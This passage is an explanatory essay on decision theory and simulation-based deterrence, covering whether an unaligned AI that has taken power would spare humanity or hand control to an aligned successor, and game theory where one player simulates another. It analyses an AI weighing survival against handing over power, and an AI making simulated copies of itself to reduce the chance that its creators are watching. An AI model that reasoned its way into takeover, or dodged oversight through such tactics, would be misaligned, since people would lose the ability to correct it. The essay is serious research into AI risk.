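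This construction works exactly when F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions, with no negative coefficients. The formula above qualifies because it can be rewritten in terms of p and 1 − p. If F is only continuous, so that a small change in the agent's policy never makes it jump, the agent can approximate it by imagining more and more simulations. Some policies compatible with CDT then get closer and closer to the best one. If F is also differentiable, meaning roughly that it has a definite slope everywhere, the agent can avoid the approximation in two ways. It can imagine simulations that reproduce only the effects of small changes in its policy. Or it can use a rule called Generalised Generalised Thirding, which needs no simulations and gives each party a weight that reflects how that party's behaviour responds to changes in the agent's own.

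Cooper and colleagues also prove that if F can jump, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will make the best policy compatible with CDT in every problem. A reasonable theory here is one that gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being anything that couldn't exist. The method also requires parties who randomise to do so independently each time they act.

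The number of simulations in such a model is partly arbitrary. Theodora could do anything with four simulations that she could do with three, by ignoring one. Dorothea's probability of being simulated would rise from 6/7 to 8/9, but the same policies would be compatible with CDT. Dorothea therefore needs to know how much her choice would matter in a simulation, as well as how likely she is to be in one.

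### A rule for sparing the planet

Suppose the agent in the running example, before taking its own existence as evidence, assigns probability p to a world where creators reward sparing the planet. In that world, the creators run N simulations of an agent in its position and give R planets to each simulated agent that complies. The agent assigns the remaining probability, 1 − p, to a world with one unsimulated agent, which loses c by complying. All these agents have the same evidence. Assume for now that the creators keep their word and that the agent's goals are linear in resources, so it values the thousandth planet as much as the first.

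A UDT agent compares the policies of complying and refusing. If the creators exist, complying earns NR planets in total. If they don't, it costs c. UDT therefore recommends complying if

pNR > (1 − p)c

A CDT agent considers only what its own act would cause. Complying gains it R if it is simulated and loses it c if it isn't. Under self-indication, the agent gives the creators' world N times as much weight, because N agents there have its evidence, so it complies if pN × R > (1 − p)c, which is the same rule. Under self-sampling, if the reference class is all the agents that share its evidence, the creators' world gets no extra weight for containing more of them, so the agent complies only if pR > (1 − p)c.

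An EDT agent treats its own compliance as a sign that every agent with the same evidence complies. In the creators' world, that would mean NR planets in rewards. Under self-sampling, the agent therefore complies if pNR > (1 − p)c, as a UDT agent does. Under self-indication, it complies if pN²R > (1 − p)c, because it counts the simulated agents twice, first when it gives extra weight to the world that contains them and again when it adds up their rewards.

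Now let p = 0.01 and c = 1, so that the right-hand side of each inequality is 0.99. The table gives the left-hand side for three ways in which creators could spend 500 planets:

| | N = 50, R = 10 | N = 500, R = 1 | N = 5, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CDT with self-indication | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| EDT with self-sampling | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CDT with self-sampling | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| EDT with self-indication | 250 | 2,500 | 25 |

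With 50 simulations and a reward of ten planets each, every agent complies except the one that combines CDT with self-sampling. That agent also refuses with 500 simulations and one planet each. It complies only when the reward for a single agent exceeds 99 planets, however many simulations there are.

An EDT agent that accepts self-indication makes the opposite mistake. If N stays at 50 and R at 10 but p falls to 0.001, a policy of complying on average gains 0.5 planets and loses 0.999, so it is a bad policy. The agent complies anyway, because pN²R is 25.

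The cost c may be far more than one planet. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists ways in which an attempt to deter a hostile AI with simulations might fail. One is that the AI's goals are linear in resources and even a tiny change in its behaviour carries a substantial minimum cost or risk. Suppose the agent expects to control ten billion planets, and sparing one would add a one-in-a-million risk of losing all the others. Then c is about 10,001 planets, and with p = 0.01 the creators would have to offer more than 990,000 planets in total.

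### Why the pairings matter

The Sleeping Beauty problem shows why CDT with self-indication agrees with UDT. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves a similar result for variants of the problem in which the total payoff is the sum of the gains and losses at each waking. The average payoff weights each waking by the probability of the coin result that leads to it, and a thirder's credence in being at that waking is proportional to the same probability. A thirder who follows CDT and does what seems best each time she wakes therefore also maximises the payoff she could have expected beforehand.

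The planet example is additive in this way, because each simulated agent's reward depends only on what that agent does. Whether a CDT agent should comply doesn't depend on what it expects its copies to do, so it can't settle on a bad policy as Dorothea can. That would change if the creators rewarded the simulated agents only when all 50 complied. A CDT agent that expected the other 49 to refuse would see no benefit in complying, so CDT would allow it to refuse even when the creators' offer was good.

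A halfer who follows CDT can also fall victim to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer position, discusses one by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Before the experiment, the woman accepts a bet that, in round numbers, wins 15 dollars on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes, she can accept another that wins 10 dollars on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer thinks all these bets are fair. But if the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10, and if it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she ends up five dollars worse off either way.

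A halfer who follows EDT can avoid this Dutch book. She notices that if she accepts the waking bet once, she will accept it at every waking and lose 20 dollars on tails rather than 10, so she refuses. The philosopher Rachael Briggs therefore concluded that only halfers who follow CDT are vulnerable.

Conitzer (2015) argues in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* that a Dutch book can also exploit followers of EDT, whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument assumes that an agent's choice is evidence of what it would do when its information is different but symmetrical. For example, an agent in a red room might expect to make the same choice in a blue room that is otherwise identical. EDT with self-sampling therefore matches UDT in the planet example only because every agent has exactly the same evidence.

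Small differences in evidence are a problem for CDT too. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who face the same choice but wear differently coloured shoes, so each can see which twin she is. Unless she still assigns some credence to being the other twin, CDT gives her no reason to cooperate, however similarly they think.

UDT doesn't require an agent to have a view about which copy it is, so someone who rejects Elga's principle can still use the first inequality. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory also lets identical agents choose without first deciding which copy they are. He makes the practical claim that following it allows certain gains, but doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory.

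An agent's goals can also affect how it should count its copies. If it cares about the average number of planets per copy rather than the total, even UDT recommends complying only if pR > (1 − p)c, because dividing the total reward by the number of copies cancels N. For an agent with this unusual goal, CDT with self-sampling gives the right answer.

The disagreements in the table also depend on placing the creators and the unsimulated agent in different possible worlds. Suppose instead that the universe is large enough to contain both, as in Matolcsi's example of many branches of history, and that the agent knows there is one civilisation running 50 simulations for every 99 unsimulated agents. The agent's probability of being simulated is then 50/149, or 34 per cent, under both self-sampling and self-indication, because there is only one possible world to consider. A CDT agent compares an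 expected gain of 50/149 × 10 planets with an expected loss of 99/149 × 1. An EDT or UDT agent compares a total gain of 500 planets with a total loss of 99. All of them comply, and with any other numbers they would still all make the same choice. The dispute between self-sampling and self-indication matters only to the extent that the agent doubts that the universe contains such creators.

### Many small rewards or a few large ones?

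Under the shared rule, only the product NR matters, the number of simulations times the reward. If the creators run 500 simulations instead of 50, a CDT agent that accepts self-indication has ten times the odds of being simulated. But if the creators have the same number of planets to give away, they must also divide the reward by ten, and the two changes cancel. An agent with linear goals is indifferent between a likely small reward and an unlikely large one with the same average value. Creators who had to pay for computing would prefer to run fewer simulations.

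Creators who don't know how the agent reasons have a harder choice. An agent that uses CDT with self-sampling responds to the size of each reward but not to the number of simulations, so a few simulations with large rewards would suit it. An agent that disregards small probabilities, as people often do, needs many simulations with smaller rewards. With p = 0.01 and self-indication, five simulations give it a 5 per cent chance of being simulated, and 500 give it an 83 per cent chance. It might ignore the 5 per cent chance even if the reward were 100 planets, but act on the 83 per cent chance for a single planet.

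The number of simulations also matters to an agent that cares about its own survival. Extra planets can't compensate such an agent for a low probability of being simulated, because they don't make its survival any more complete. Similarly, Dr. Evil fears being tortured, so he cares about how likely he is to be Dup.

Matolcsi thinks creators could ask much more of an AI that cares only about surviving, protecting its reward signal, or finishing a large but limited task. They could ask it to hand over power to a new AI that is aligned with humanity and will protect the old one. In a simulation, an AI that did this would be certain to survive. One that only spared the humans on its planet would have a 50 per cent chance, and one that did neither would have at most 25 per cent. (Whether such terms amount to a threat is another matter.)

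Suppose that an unsimulated AI is sure to survive if it keeps power, and has a 90 per cent chance if it hands power over. With p = 0.01 and self-indication, an AI that doesn't know whether it is simulated has these chances of survival:

| | N = 5 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over power | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Only spares the humans | 98% | 83% | 58% |
| Does neither | 96% | 75% | 37% |

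The AI does best to spare the humans and keep power if there are five simulations, but to hand power over if there are 50 or 500, although the creators offer each simulated AI the same terms. Under self-sampling, its probability of being simulated would stay at 1 per cent however many simulations there were, and it would keep power in all three cases.

### Could an agent protect itself by making copies?

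If the number of copies affects what an agent believes, the agent might try to change that number. Nelson's original 2007 list includes the possibility that an AI following something like EDT would create many simulated copies of itself. Dr. Evil's brains in vats serve the same purpose.

Suppose an unsimulated AI makes 1,000 simulated copies of itself, each with the evidence it had when it was deciding whether to spare the planet, and that the AIs in the creators' simulations can't do the same. With p = 0.01 and N = 50, the agents in the creators' simulations have a total weight of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 under self-indication. The unsimulated AI and its copies have a weight of 0.99 × 1,001, or about 991. If the AI makes the copies, its probability of being in one of the creators' simulations falls from 34 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. An AI that fears its creators would welcome this news, so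 EDT gives it a reason to make the copies. But the copies don't reduce the danger to an AI that is already in one of the creators' simulations.

EDT's critics call this managing the news. The philosopher David Lewis made the charge in 1981, writing that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong example, Newcomb's problem, where FDT agrees with EDT. Making copies is a better example, at least for an agent that only wants planets. The copies earn no planets and lose none, so pNR and (1 − p)c stay the same, and a UDT agent has no reason to make them. Neither does a CDT agent that uses self-indication. It becomes more confident that it is one of its own copies, but if it is, its choice makes no difference, so the copies don't affect its decision.

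Copying would also fail if the simulated AIs could copy themselves. Each of the 50 would make 1,000 copies, and the ratio between the two groups would not change. The unsimulated AI can shift the ratio only if the creators prevent their simulated AIs from making copies, but those creators would see their attempts and could treat them as refusals.

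## Why would the creators pay?

The previous section's rules for complying rest on the assumption that creators keep their word, but nothing inside a simulation can make them do so. The creators see what the agent did before they decide whether to reward it, and by then they have what they wanted. The agent can't sue them or retaliate, and it may never learn that they broke a promise, because they control everything it sees.

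An agent can allow for this by discounting the reward. Let q be the probability that the creators pay an agent that has complied. A UDT agent should then comply if

pqNR > (1 − p)c

The agent complies if q is above about 0.2, assuming that p = 0.01, there are 50 simulations, each simulated agent is offered ten planets, and complying means giving up one planet. Creators therefore don't need a perfect reputation, but the agent needs some reason to think that they will hand over the planets.

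### Paying for information one already has

In the example of the simulated mathematicians, the creators promise a longer life to whoever proves a certain theorem. Once someone finds the proof, the creators can copy it. Extending the prover's life would use computing power and bring them nothing more. If they want no further theorems, then under causal decision theory (CDT) they should save the computing power.

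If the creators do want more theorems, they have an ordinary reason to pay, since mathematicians who see a colleague cheated may stop working. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which two great powers have no higher authority to enforce an agreement. Repeated dealings can sustain such an agreement if each side can observe the other, no single breach is decisive, and both sides care enough about the future. The first two conditions don't hold here, because the mathematicians see only what their creators show them, and the creators can end the mathematicians' world in one step. The creators could also restore a copy of the world saved before the breach and continue with people who don't remember the broken promise.

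A reward that the other mathematicians can watch would be better evidence that the creators pay than one given outside the simulation. If the winner goes on living among them in full detail, faking her life may take as much computing as extending it. The creators could easily fake an outside reward, because nobody inside could see whether they gave it. Creators who can design the mathematicians may not need rewards at all, since they could make them love mathematics for its own sake.

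When creators can gain nothing further by paying, their remaining reason to pay is that the agent might have predicted whether they would. The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A man without cash is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if she expects him to withdraw cash and pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so he won't pay if he follows CDT, and the driver, foreseeing this, leaves him in the desert. If he follows UDT, she expects him to pay, so she gives him the lift.

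The creators are in the hitchhiker's position and the mathematician is in the driver's, but she has never met them and probably understands them poorly. If she would make the same guess about them whether or not they were going to pay, a policy of paying gets them no more work than a policy of cheating, and even UDT gives them no reason to pay. Formal work on games with simulation makes precise how well one party must predict the other.

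### Paying so that someone else will expect it

In indirect trade, the creators want to influence an unsimulated AI that never sees anyone receive a payment. *Acausal Trade*, an entry in LessWrong's encyclopedia, points out that parties who can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement cooperate only because each can predict the other well. The creators' payments help them only if the unsimulated AI expects creators like them to pay.

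CDT can recommend that an agent comply if it may be simulated, but it gives creators no reason to pay if they are sure they are not simulated. Nothing they do will affect the unsimulated AI, so if influencing that AI is all they want, CDT also recommends against running the simulations.

Under EDT, the creators' reason to pay depends on whether they have already looked at their simulations. Before they look, learning that they are the sort of people who pay would be good news about what AIs elsewhere do, provided that those AIs predict them well. But if they have already watched 50 simulated AIs spare the planet, they have strong evidence that unsimulated AIs, which can't tell that they aren't simulated, do so too. Paying would add little to this good news, so they have little reason to pay. (Under EDT, the hitchhiker also keeps his money, because he already knows that he is in town.) Creators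 who follow EDT would therefore want to commit to paying before they look.

### Can anyone make promises for a richer later self?

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes an offer from people alive now, who promise to run the simulations and pay later if their civilisation survives the arrival of advanced AI and spreads through the universe. An AI that takes over may read the promise before it does, so even a follower of CDT has a causal reason to make the promise today. It is less clear whether anyone would have a reason to keep it a million years later.

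Matolcsi wants to commit himself now because he fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and giving up a small part of the universe to prevent this seems an obviously good deal. If he survives, he will no longer feel that fear, and he may have become a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing and would rather fill the ten planets with happy people. He thinks of the promise as his present self yelling at his future self to pay anyway.

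In the comments on the proposal, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, advised Matolcsi to commit only to thinking carefully about the argument later, and to carrying out the scheme if it still seemed good. Shlegeris thought acausal trade might be very dangerous and saw no need for stronger commitments. Matolcsi agreed that a blanket commitment would be unwise while nobody knows how to handle blackmail. But he worried that his later self, with nothing at stake, would think carefully and conclude that he was a total utilitarian after all. He suggested promising to go ahead as long as no serious new problems appeared and the benefits and drawbacks still looked about the same as in 2024.

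Wei Dai doubted that anyone could make such a commitment, because nothing people do today would bind them in that distant future. He compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever has lots of it, then ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi accepted the comparison but changed the amount. He thinks that if a child solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his adult wealth on action figures, or ten cents out of ten million dollars, he would usually keep his word.

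Dai replied that giving up a small fraction of our wealth seems cheap now but may not always. The value we get from money now grows roughly with its logarithm, partly because we spend it as a means to other ends and use up the best opportunities first. Future utilitarians who spend resources directly on what they ultimately value won't run out of good opportunities like this, so a hundred-millionth of their resources will matter much more to them. Dai granted that people might keep such promises in case they owe something to their former selves, but he expected that future people wouldn't see it that way.

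Dai seems right that a promise alone does not bind anyone. Forethought considers stronger methods but finds problems with the familiar ones. An escrow account can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet, and courts may not enforce a contract over future income. It suggests that people might someday build AI systems to enforce an agreement even against the interests of whoever built them. Such a system would have to exist early, because some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain, just as nobody will insure a house against lightning that has already struck it. But a system strong enough to override a selfish change of mind would also override a wise one, which worries Shlegeris.

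Another commenter argued that the promise could work without binding anyone. A young AI can't know whether later humans will keep the promise, so it might put the probability at one half. That would be enough for it to comply, since the numbers above require only 0.2. But an AI that understood how civilisations change as they grow rich might estimate a much lower probability. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to keep a deal it made when it was young. Anyone who accepts this about AI has to explain why a vastly more powerful humanity would be different. Perhaps some humans would still value keeping promises for its own sake.

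### Would an updateless civilisation pay without a promise?

A UDT agent can pay without having promised to. In Dai's coin example, it pays 100 dollars after seeing heads because paying looked like the best policy before the toss. Creators who know that their civilisation survived are in a similar position. If an AI in the other outcome would have spared the planet only because it expected survivors to pay, a UDT civilisation may pay for the same reason.

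A commenter asked Dai how his doubts about commitment fit with his support for UDT. Dai answered that he no longer fully endorses the theory. He still prefers it to every other specific approach he knows, but it has many open problems and he thinks someone may find a replacement. If his later self follows something like UDT, it will be because that self thinks it right, not because of an earlier commitment. He likes the idea of building UDT into AIs even less, because they might then never give it up.

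The commenter cared only about the real world, and saw no independent reason to accept rules that link a person's choices at different times. On this view, if the AI takeover never happened anywhere, survivors who give away planets help nobody. Dai found it puzzling that, on such a view, a person's earlier self would sometimes want to overrule the later one, even though the later self knows more about which world is real. The commenter replied that the two selves have different incentives, like the hitchhiker before and after his rescue. The dispute matters less if all branches of history are real, because then the people who need saving exist.

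UDT deals with only half of Matolcsi's worry. His later self will have learnt that he survived, and may also have different values. The news of its survival wouldn't stop a UDT agent from paying, but a change in values could. Suppose that survival and takeover were equally likely in advance, and that survivors give one simulated AI ten planets so that one planet will be spared after a takeover. For someone who values every planet equally, this policy is worth on average

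0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 planets

so a total utilitarian who follows UDT refuses too.

### Who gains from the trade?

Creators gain most if they have diminishing returns to resources, meaning each extra planet is worth less to them the more they already have. Forethought illustrates this with a contest in which the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with one. If the value of resources grows with their logarithm, this gamble is only as good as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, so an agreement to take 5,000 units each is far better for both. A country that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to agree.

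Indirect trade works like insurance. People pay a premium of ten planets if their civilisation survives, and receive one planet if an AI takes over. At even odds, they pay on average ten times what they receive. An AI that values every planet equally would gladly sell this policy. People with the same values shouldn't buy it, but many people care far more about keeping the first planet, with everyone they know on it, than about adding another to a billion.

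Suppose that x planets are worth log₁₀(1 + x) to humanity. A billion planets are then worth 9. Giving up 500 of them, the total reward in the earlier example, lowers this by about 0.0000002, while having one planet instead of none adds 0.3. At even odds, the benefit is more than a million times the cost. (Whether survivors could afford to save every world that needs it is a further question.)

Matolcsi agrees that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian. He describes himself as having an inner parliament in which the utilitarian faction has no interest in the deal, and other factions simply don't want his friends and their children to be killed. His suggested prices reflect this:

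- He would pay ten planets for leaving people alone, with a deduction in proportion to the number killed during the takeover.
- He would pay at least two planets if some people remained permanently alive and free.
- He would also pay two if the AI killed everyone but ran their uploaded minds, provided that the copies had experiences like those of the originals.
- He would add up to ten planets for improvements to the Earth that he approved of and its inhabitants didn't really object to.

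Soares, whose objections Matolcsi answers, guesses that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, since people have more fun together than apart. Trading away planets would then be an even greater loss than it is for a total utilitarian. Matolcsi replies that people who disagree can give up planets from their own share, as long as the future allows for differences of opinion. He also thinks that people who warn that AI will probably kill everyone's children, but would not commit a billionth of humanity's future resources to preventing it, should admit that they care mainly about filling the universe.

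One commenter asked why survivors should save a planet in another branch when they could recreate the Earth in their own, either physically or as a simulation. With ten planets, they could make ten Earths instead of saving one. This is a good reason for survivors to refuse the trade if they want as many good lives as possible. But Matolcsi wants to save the particular people an AI is about to kill, and copies elsewhere don't help them.

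Linear goals don't rule out every kind of trade. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as some good that everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people, and values both linearly. If everyone switches to the shared good, each loses her own simulations but gets a million times as much of the shared good as she could have made alone. By her own values, she ends up a thousand times better off. But she would do even better if everyone else switched and she didn't, which is the free-rider problem.

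Sparing inhabited planets could be such a shared good if many civilisations value it. An unsimulated AI responds to how likely creators in general are to pay, so each civilisation would prefer that the others pay. Forethought suggests that evidential decision theory (EDT) could remove this incentive to free-ride. If a very large universe contains many agents who reason alike, one who decides to free-ride learns that the others probably do too. Forethought acknowledges that this works only for agents who accept EDT and believe that their choices are correlated.

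### What else could creators want from a simulation?

Creators could also run simulations to study history, learn about aliens, collect philosophical ideas or provide entertainment. Few of these purposes give them a reason to reward good conduct. A historian who wanted to know what unsimulated people did might spoil the results by offering rewards, unless those people had also expected rewards.

Jaan Tallinn, the entrepreneur who launched Skype, proposed a purpose closer to trade. In *Why Now?* (2012), he suggested that superintelligences would try to simulate one another's origins as efficiently as possible, which might explain why we find ourselves living shortly before advanced AI arrives. A superintelligence that wants to know what others it might encounter has to understand how they come about. This answers the objection that superintelligences would be more interested in one another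 than in the creatures that came before them, and so might devote few resources to simulating us.

Davidson (2026), in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, argues that the original purpose of a simulation hardly matters. Our period comes just before civilisation can lock in lasting deals, so acausal traders would want to study it. Even a simulation made for entertainment would show who holds power after AI becomes as capable as humans, what they value, and whether they want to trade acausally. Its owners could sell this information through ordinary trade within their own universe to acausal traders, who would then need fewer simulations of their own.

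Under this arrangement, the traders pay the simulation's owners, not its inhabitants. The inhabitants unknowingly give the traders information about how civilisations like theirs behave, which may affect how the traders deal with unsimulated ones. The inhabitants benefit only if those deals serve goals they share.

Commenters on Davidson's post doubted that such sales would always happen. People produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it. There might be no buyers late in the universe's history, when few resources remained or traders had already settled their deals. A simulation made for entertainment might be a poor guide to other worlds, since its owners could run an event ten times and keep the most exciting version.

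Dai also pointed out that every decision theory has serious flaws, so nobody can be very confident that acausal trade makes sense. Even if it does, our creators may reject it, we may have nothing they want, or arranging a deal may take too many resources. Davidson replied that he wasn't very sure either, but that one can know murder is wrong without having solved ethics. He thought that EDT and UDT both seem to support acausal trade, that even CDT allows a form of it through simulations, and that only some powerful agents need to follow one of these theories. Dai answered that people are bad at surveying the possible theories, noting that nobody thought updatelessness might be worth investigating in the first half-century of decision theory.

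Dai also raised a free-rider problem. There may be too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders would have to simulate a sample and base their deals on its statistics. A civilisation could then give nothing and still benefit from the generosity of others that had never simulated it. If enough civilisations did this, trade might break down.

Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. Each could reward only the simulated civilisations that it sees rewarding their own simulations. He thinks this arrangement would be stable, because a civilisation that gave nothing would lose its own rewards. It would also give followers of CDT a reason to reward their simulated agents, because they might be simulated themselves, by creators who are watching to see whether they do.

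This reply assumes that the simulations are accurate enough to show what a particular civilisation does. If traders can only establish that, say, 70 per cent of civilisations like ours pay, one civilisation can stop paying without noticeably changing the figure. A world in which nobody gives anything would also be stable, because a single civilisation that began to give would get nothing back. Davidson was unsure whether civilisations could reach the better arrangement. He suggested that creators might also insert their own universe into the simulations that their simulated civilisations run, so that each side simulates the other.

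### What would creators owe the beings they simulate?

Creators who want to save people in other worlds may have to create many more people who can suffer. Matolcsi proposes that they do everything they can to ensure that every being they create ends up happy to have been created. Ideally, the humans and animals in the simulation would have no experiences, or consenting actors from outside would play them. If the AI would notice the difference, he would have the creators give the simulated people an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly became grateful for their lives. He prefers the first two options because not everyone believes that later happiness can make up for every harm.

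An afterlife for everyone would be a gift outside the trade and would require more resources. Matolcsi also mentions that if computer simulations aren't convincing enough, the creators could instead let life evolve on real planets under artificial skies. His standard would be much harder to meet there, since evolution would fill those planets with animals that can suffer.

The simulated AI can't be an actor, and creators can't rule out that it has experiences. If they simulated only AIs without experiences, an AI with experiences would know that it wasn't simulated and could ignore the offer. Matolcsi therefore accepts that the simulated AIs may matter morally, and thinks that creators owe something even to those that refuse to cooperate. Creators might not have to keep such an AI running forever, but it should end up satisfied that it was created. He isn't sure whether it would be permissible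 to interfere with a simulated AI's reasoning to make it underestimate humanity's chances of survival.

He would also limit what an AI could do with its reward. It could not use its ten planets to torture sentient beings. If its goals were unacceptable in some other way, he would look for a substitute that it valued as much. An AI that loved hunting foxes, for instance, might get 30 planets instead of ten but have to hunt robot foxes that feel nothing.

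These conditions leave a gap in the protection the trade is meant to provide. An AI might be constantly miserable and unable ever to be glad that it exists, yet still want to pursue its goals. If it knows that creators like Matolcsi would never make such a being, it can conclude that none of them is simulating it, and that it has no reward to lose by killing everyone. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely, and would rather accept this risk than create beings who will never find their lives worth living.

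## What has been proved about games in which one player simulates another?

An agent that complies with its creators' wishes has to trust them to pay. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) ask whether simulating another player makes it easier to trust that player. In their model, one player can simulate the other at a fixed cost, learn what it will actually do, and then choose the best response. The simulated player can't tell whether it is being simulated, or at least can't act on the knowledge.

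The proofs are about Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may be random, such as cooperating with a probability of 93 per cent.

### A trust game with a price for looking

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If Bobble has told the AI to cooperate, the arrangement makes a profit of $50,000, which they split. If Bobble has told it to defect, the AI takes everything. The table gives Alice's payoff first, in thousands of dollars:

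| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bobble | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bobble does better by defecting if there is any chance that Alice will trust it. Alice foresees this and walks out, so neither makes any money.

Now suppose that Bobble shares the AI's source code, and that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a test environment and see what it will do. In an equilibrium with simulation, Alice and Bobble both have to be somewhat unpredictable. If Alice were sure that Bobble would cooperate, she would save the $7,000 and trust it without checking, and then Bobble would do better to defect.

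Let d be the probability that Bobble, the AI, defects. If Alice trusts blindly, she gets 25(1 − d) − 100d on average. If she simulates Bobble and trusts it only when it cooperates, she gets 25(1 − d) − 7. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly rather than simulating. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 150t by defecting, and these are equal when t = 1/6. Alice therefore simulates five times out of six. On average she gains 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble gains $25,000.

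The loss that Alice avoids by looking, 100d, is exactly what looking costs her. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds in every equilibrium where the simulator sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't. Making simulation cheaper therefore doesn't make Alice use it more often. It makes Bobble more honest:

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
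|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Alice's gain falls to zero when simulating costs $20,000, and above that price she never simulates. If someone paid her to simulate, she would always do it and Bobble would always cooperate.

Simulation makes a better equilibrium possible, but if it costs anything, the players can still remain stuck without trust. If it costs $7,000 and Bobble defects at least 72 per cent of the time, Alice does best to walk out without simulating, and Bobble then gains nothing by becoming more honest.

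Economists have also found games where a small cost of looking is much more harmful. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, such as those where one firm sets its output before another, if observing the first player's choice has even a small cost, the players get the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. In the trust game, looking is worth its cost only because Bobble is unpredictable. If Bobble always did the same thing, Alice would know what it was without looking.

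### What simulation does to other games

The trust game belongs to a class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. To test whether a game belongs to this class, suppose that the simulated player could openly commit itself to one action before the simulator moved. If the result would always be better for both players than any equilibrium of the original game, the game qualifies. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation is cheap enough, such a game has an equilibrium with some simulation that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original. (They assume that whenever the simulator has two equally good replies, the simulated player doesn't mind which it chooses.)

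In one equilibrium, the simulated player nearly always takes the action it would have openly committed to, and departs from it just often enough to make simulation worth the cost. As the cost approaches zero, so does the rate of departures, and both players do almost as well as they would with an open commitment.

Simulation also makes many games easier to solve when it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small positive amount. Nobody knows a fast method for finding the equilibria of games in general. But with this small reduction, if the payoffs are drawn at random so that there are no ties, each player in equilibrium either takes a single action or randomises between two. A computer can then find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. Ties can remove this advantage. The longer version of *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* shows how to construct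 games with simulation that are as hard to solve as any other game of similar size. Computing whether simulation would benefit the players is also hard in general.

Simulation can leave both players worse off. Suppose one player invites another to join a business that will earn each of them 100. The second player will keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison, so he leaves the account alone and the business goes ahead. But if he can easily simulate her choosing the password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to join, so neither earns the 100.

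Having the option to simulate another player can leave a player worse off, even if simulation is free. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated player can go left or right, and prefers left whatever the simulator does. Without simulation, it goes left, and the simulator's best reply gives the simulator 2 and the simulated player 1. But if the simulated player expects to be simulated, it can go right, and the simulator's best reply then gives the simulator 1 and the simulated player 2. Creators who always watch an agent might be in a similar position, because the agent can do something inconvenient and leave them to adapt to it.

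### If the simulator learns only the odds

Alice could predict Bobble's AI so well because she learnt what it would do, including the result of any random choice. This may be unrealistic, since an AI could use a source of randomness that the simulator can't reproduce. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study the case where the simulator learns only the probabilities. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, learning that a robot plays each move a third of the time doesn't help an opponent, who could win every game by knowing its next move.

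Their trust game has slightly different numbers. Alice and Bob each gain 20 if she trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulating the robot reduces Alice's payoff by 2. If Bob was going to use a robot that always cooperates, he could replace it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the rate until the robot cooperates only 100/120, or about 83 per cent, of the time, when trusting it gains Alice nothing on average. By then she can't recover the 2 she loses by simulating, so she has no reason to simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

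They prove that this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that both players prefer if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before making its own. The theorem assumes that the simulated player never chooses a reply when another would be better for both players. This result counts against trade with creators, who see whether an agent has complied before they decide whether to pay. Suppose the agent could use a few resources to predict them, but could learn only the probability that they would pay. In the planet example, the agent should comply if that probability is above about 0.2. Creators who knew this would want to pay with a probability only slightly above that threshold, which would leave the agent with almost no gain and no reason to use resources on predicting them.

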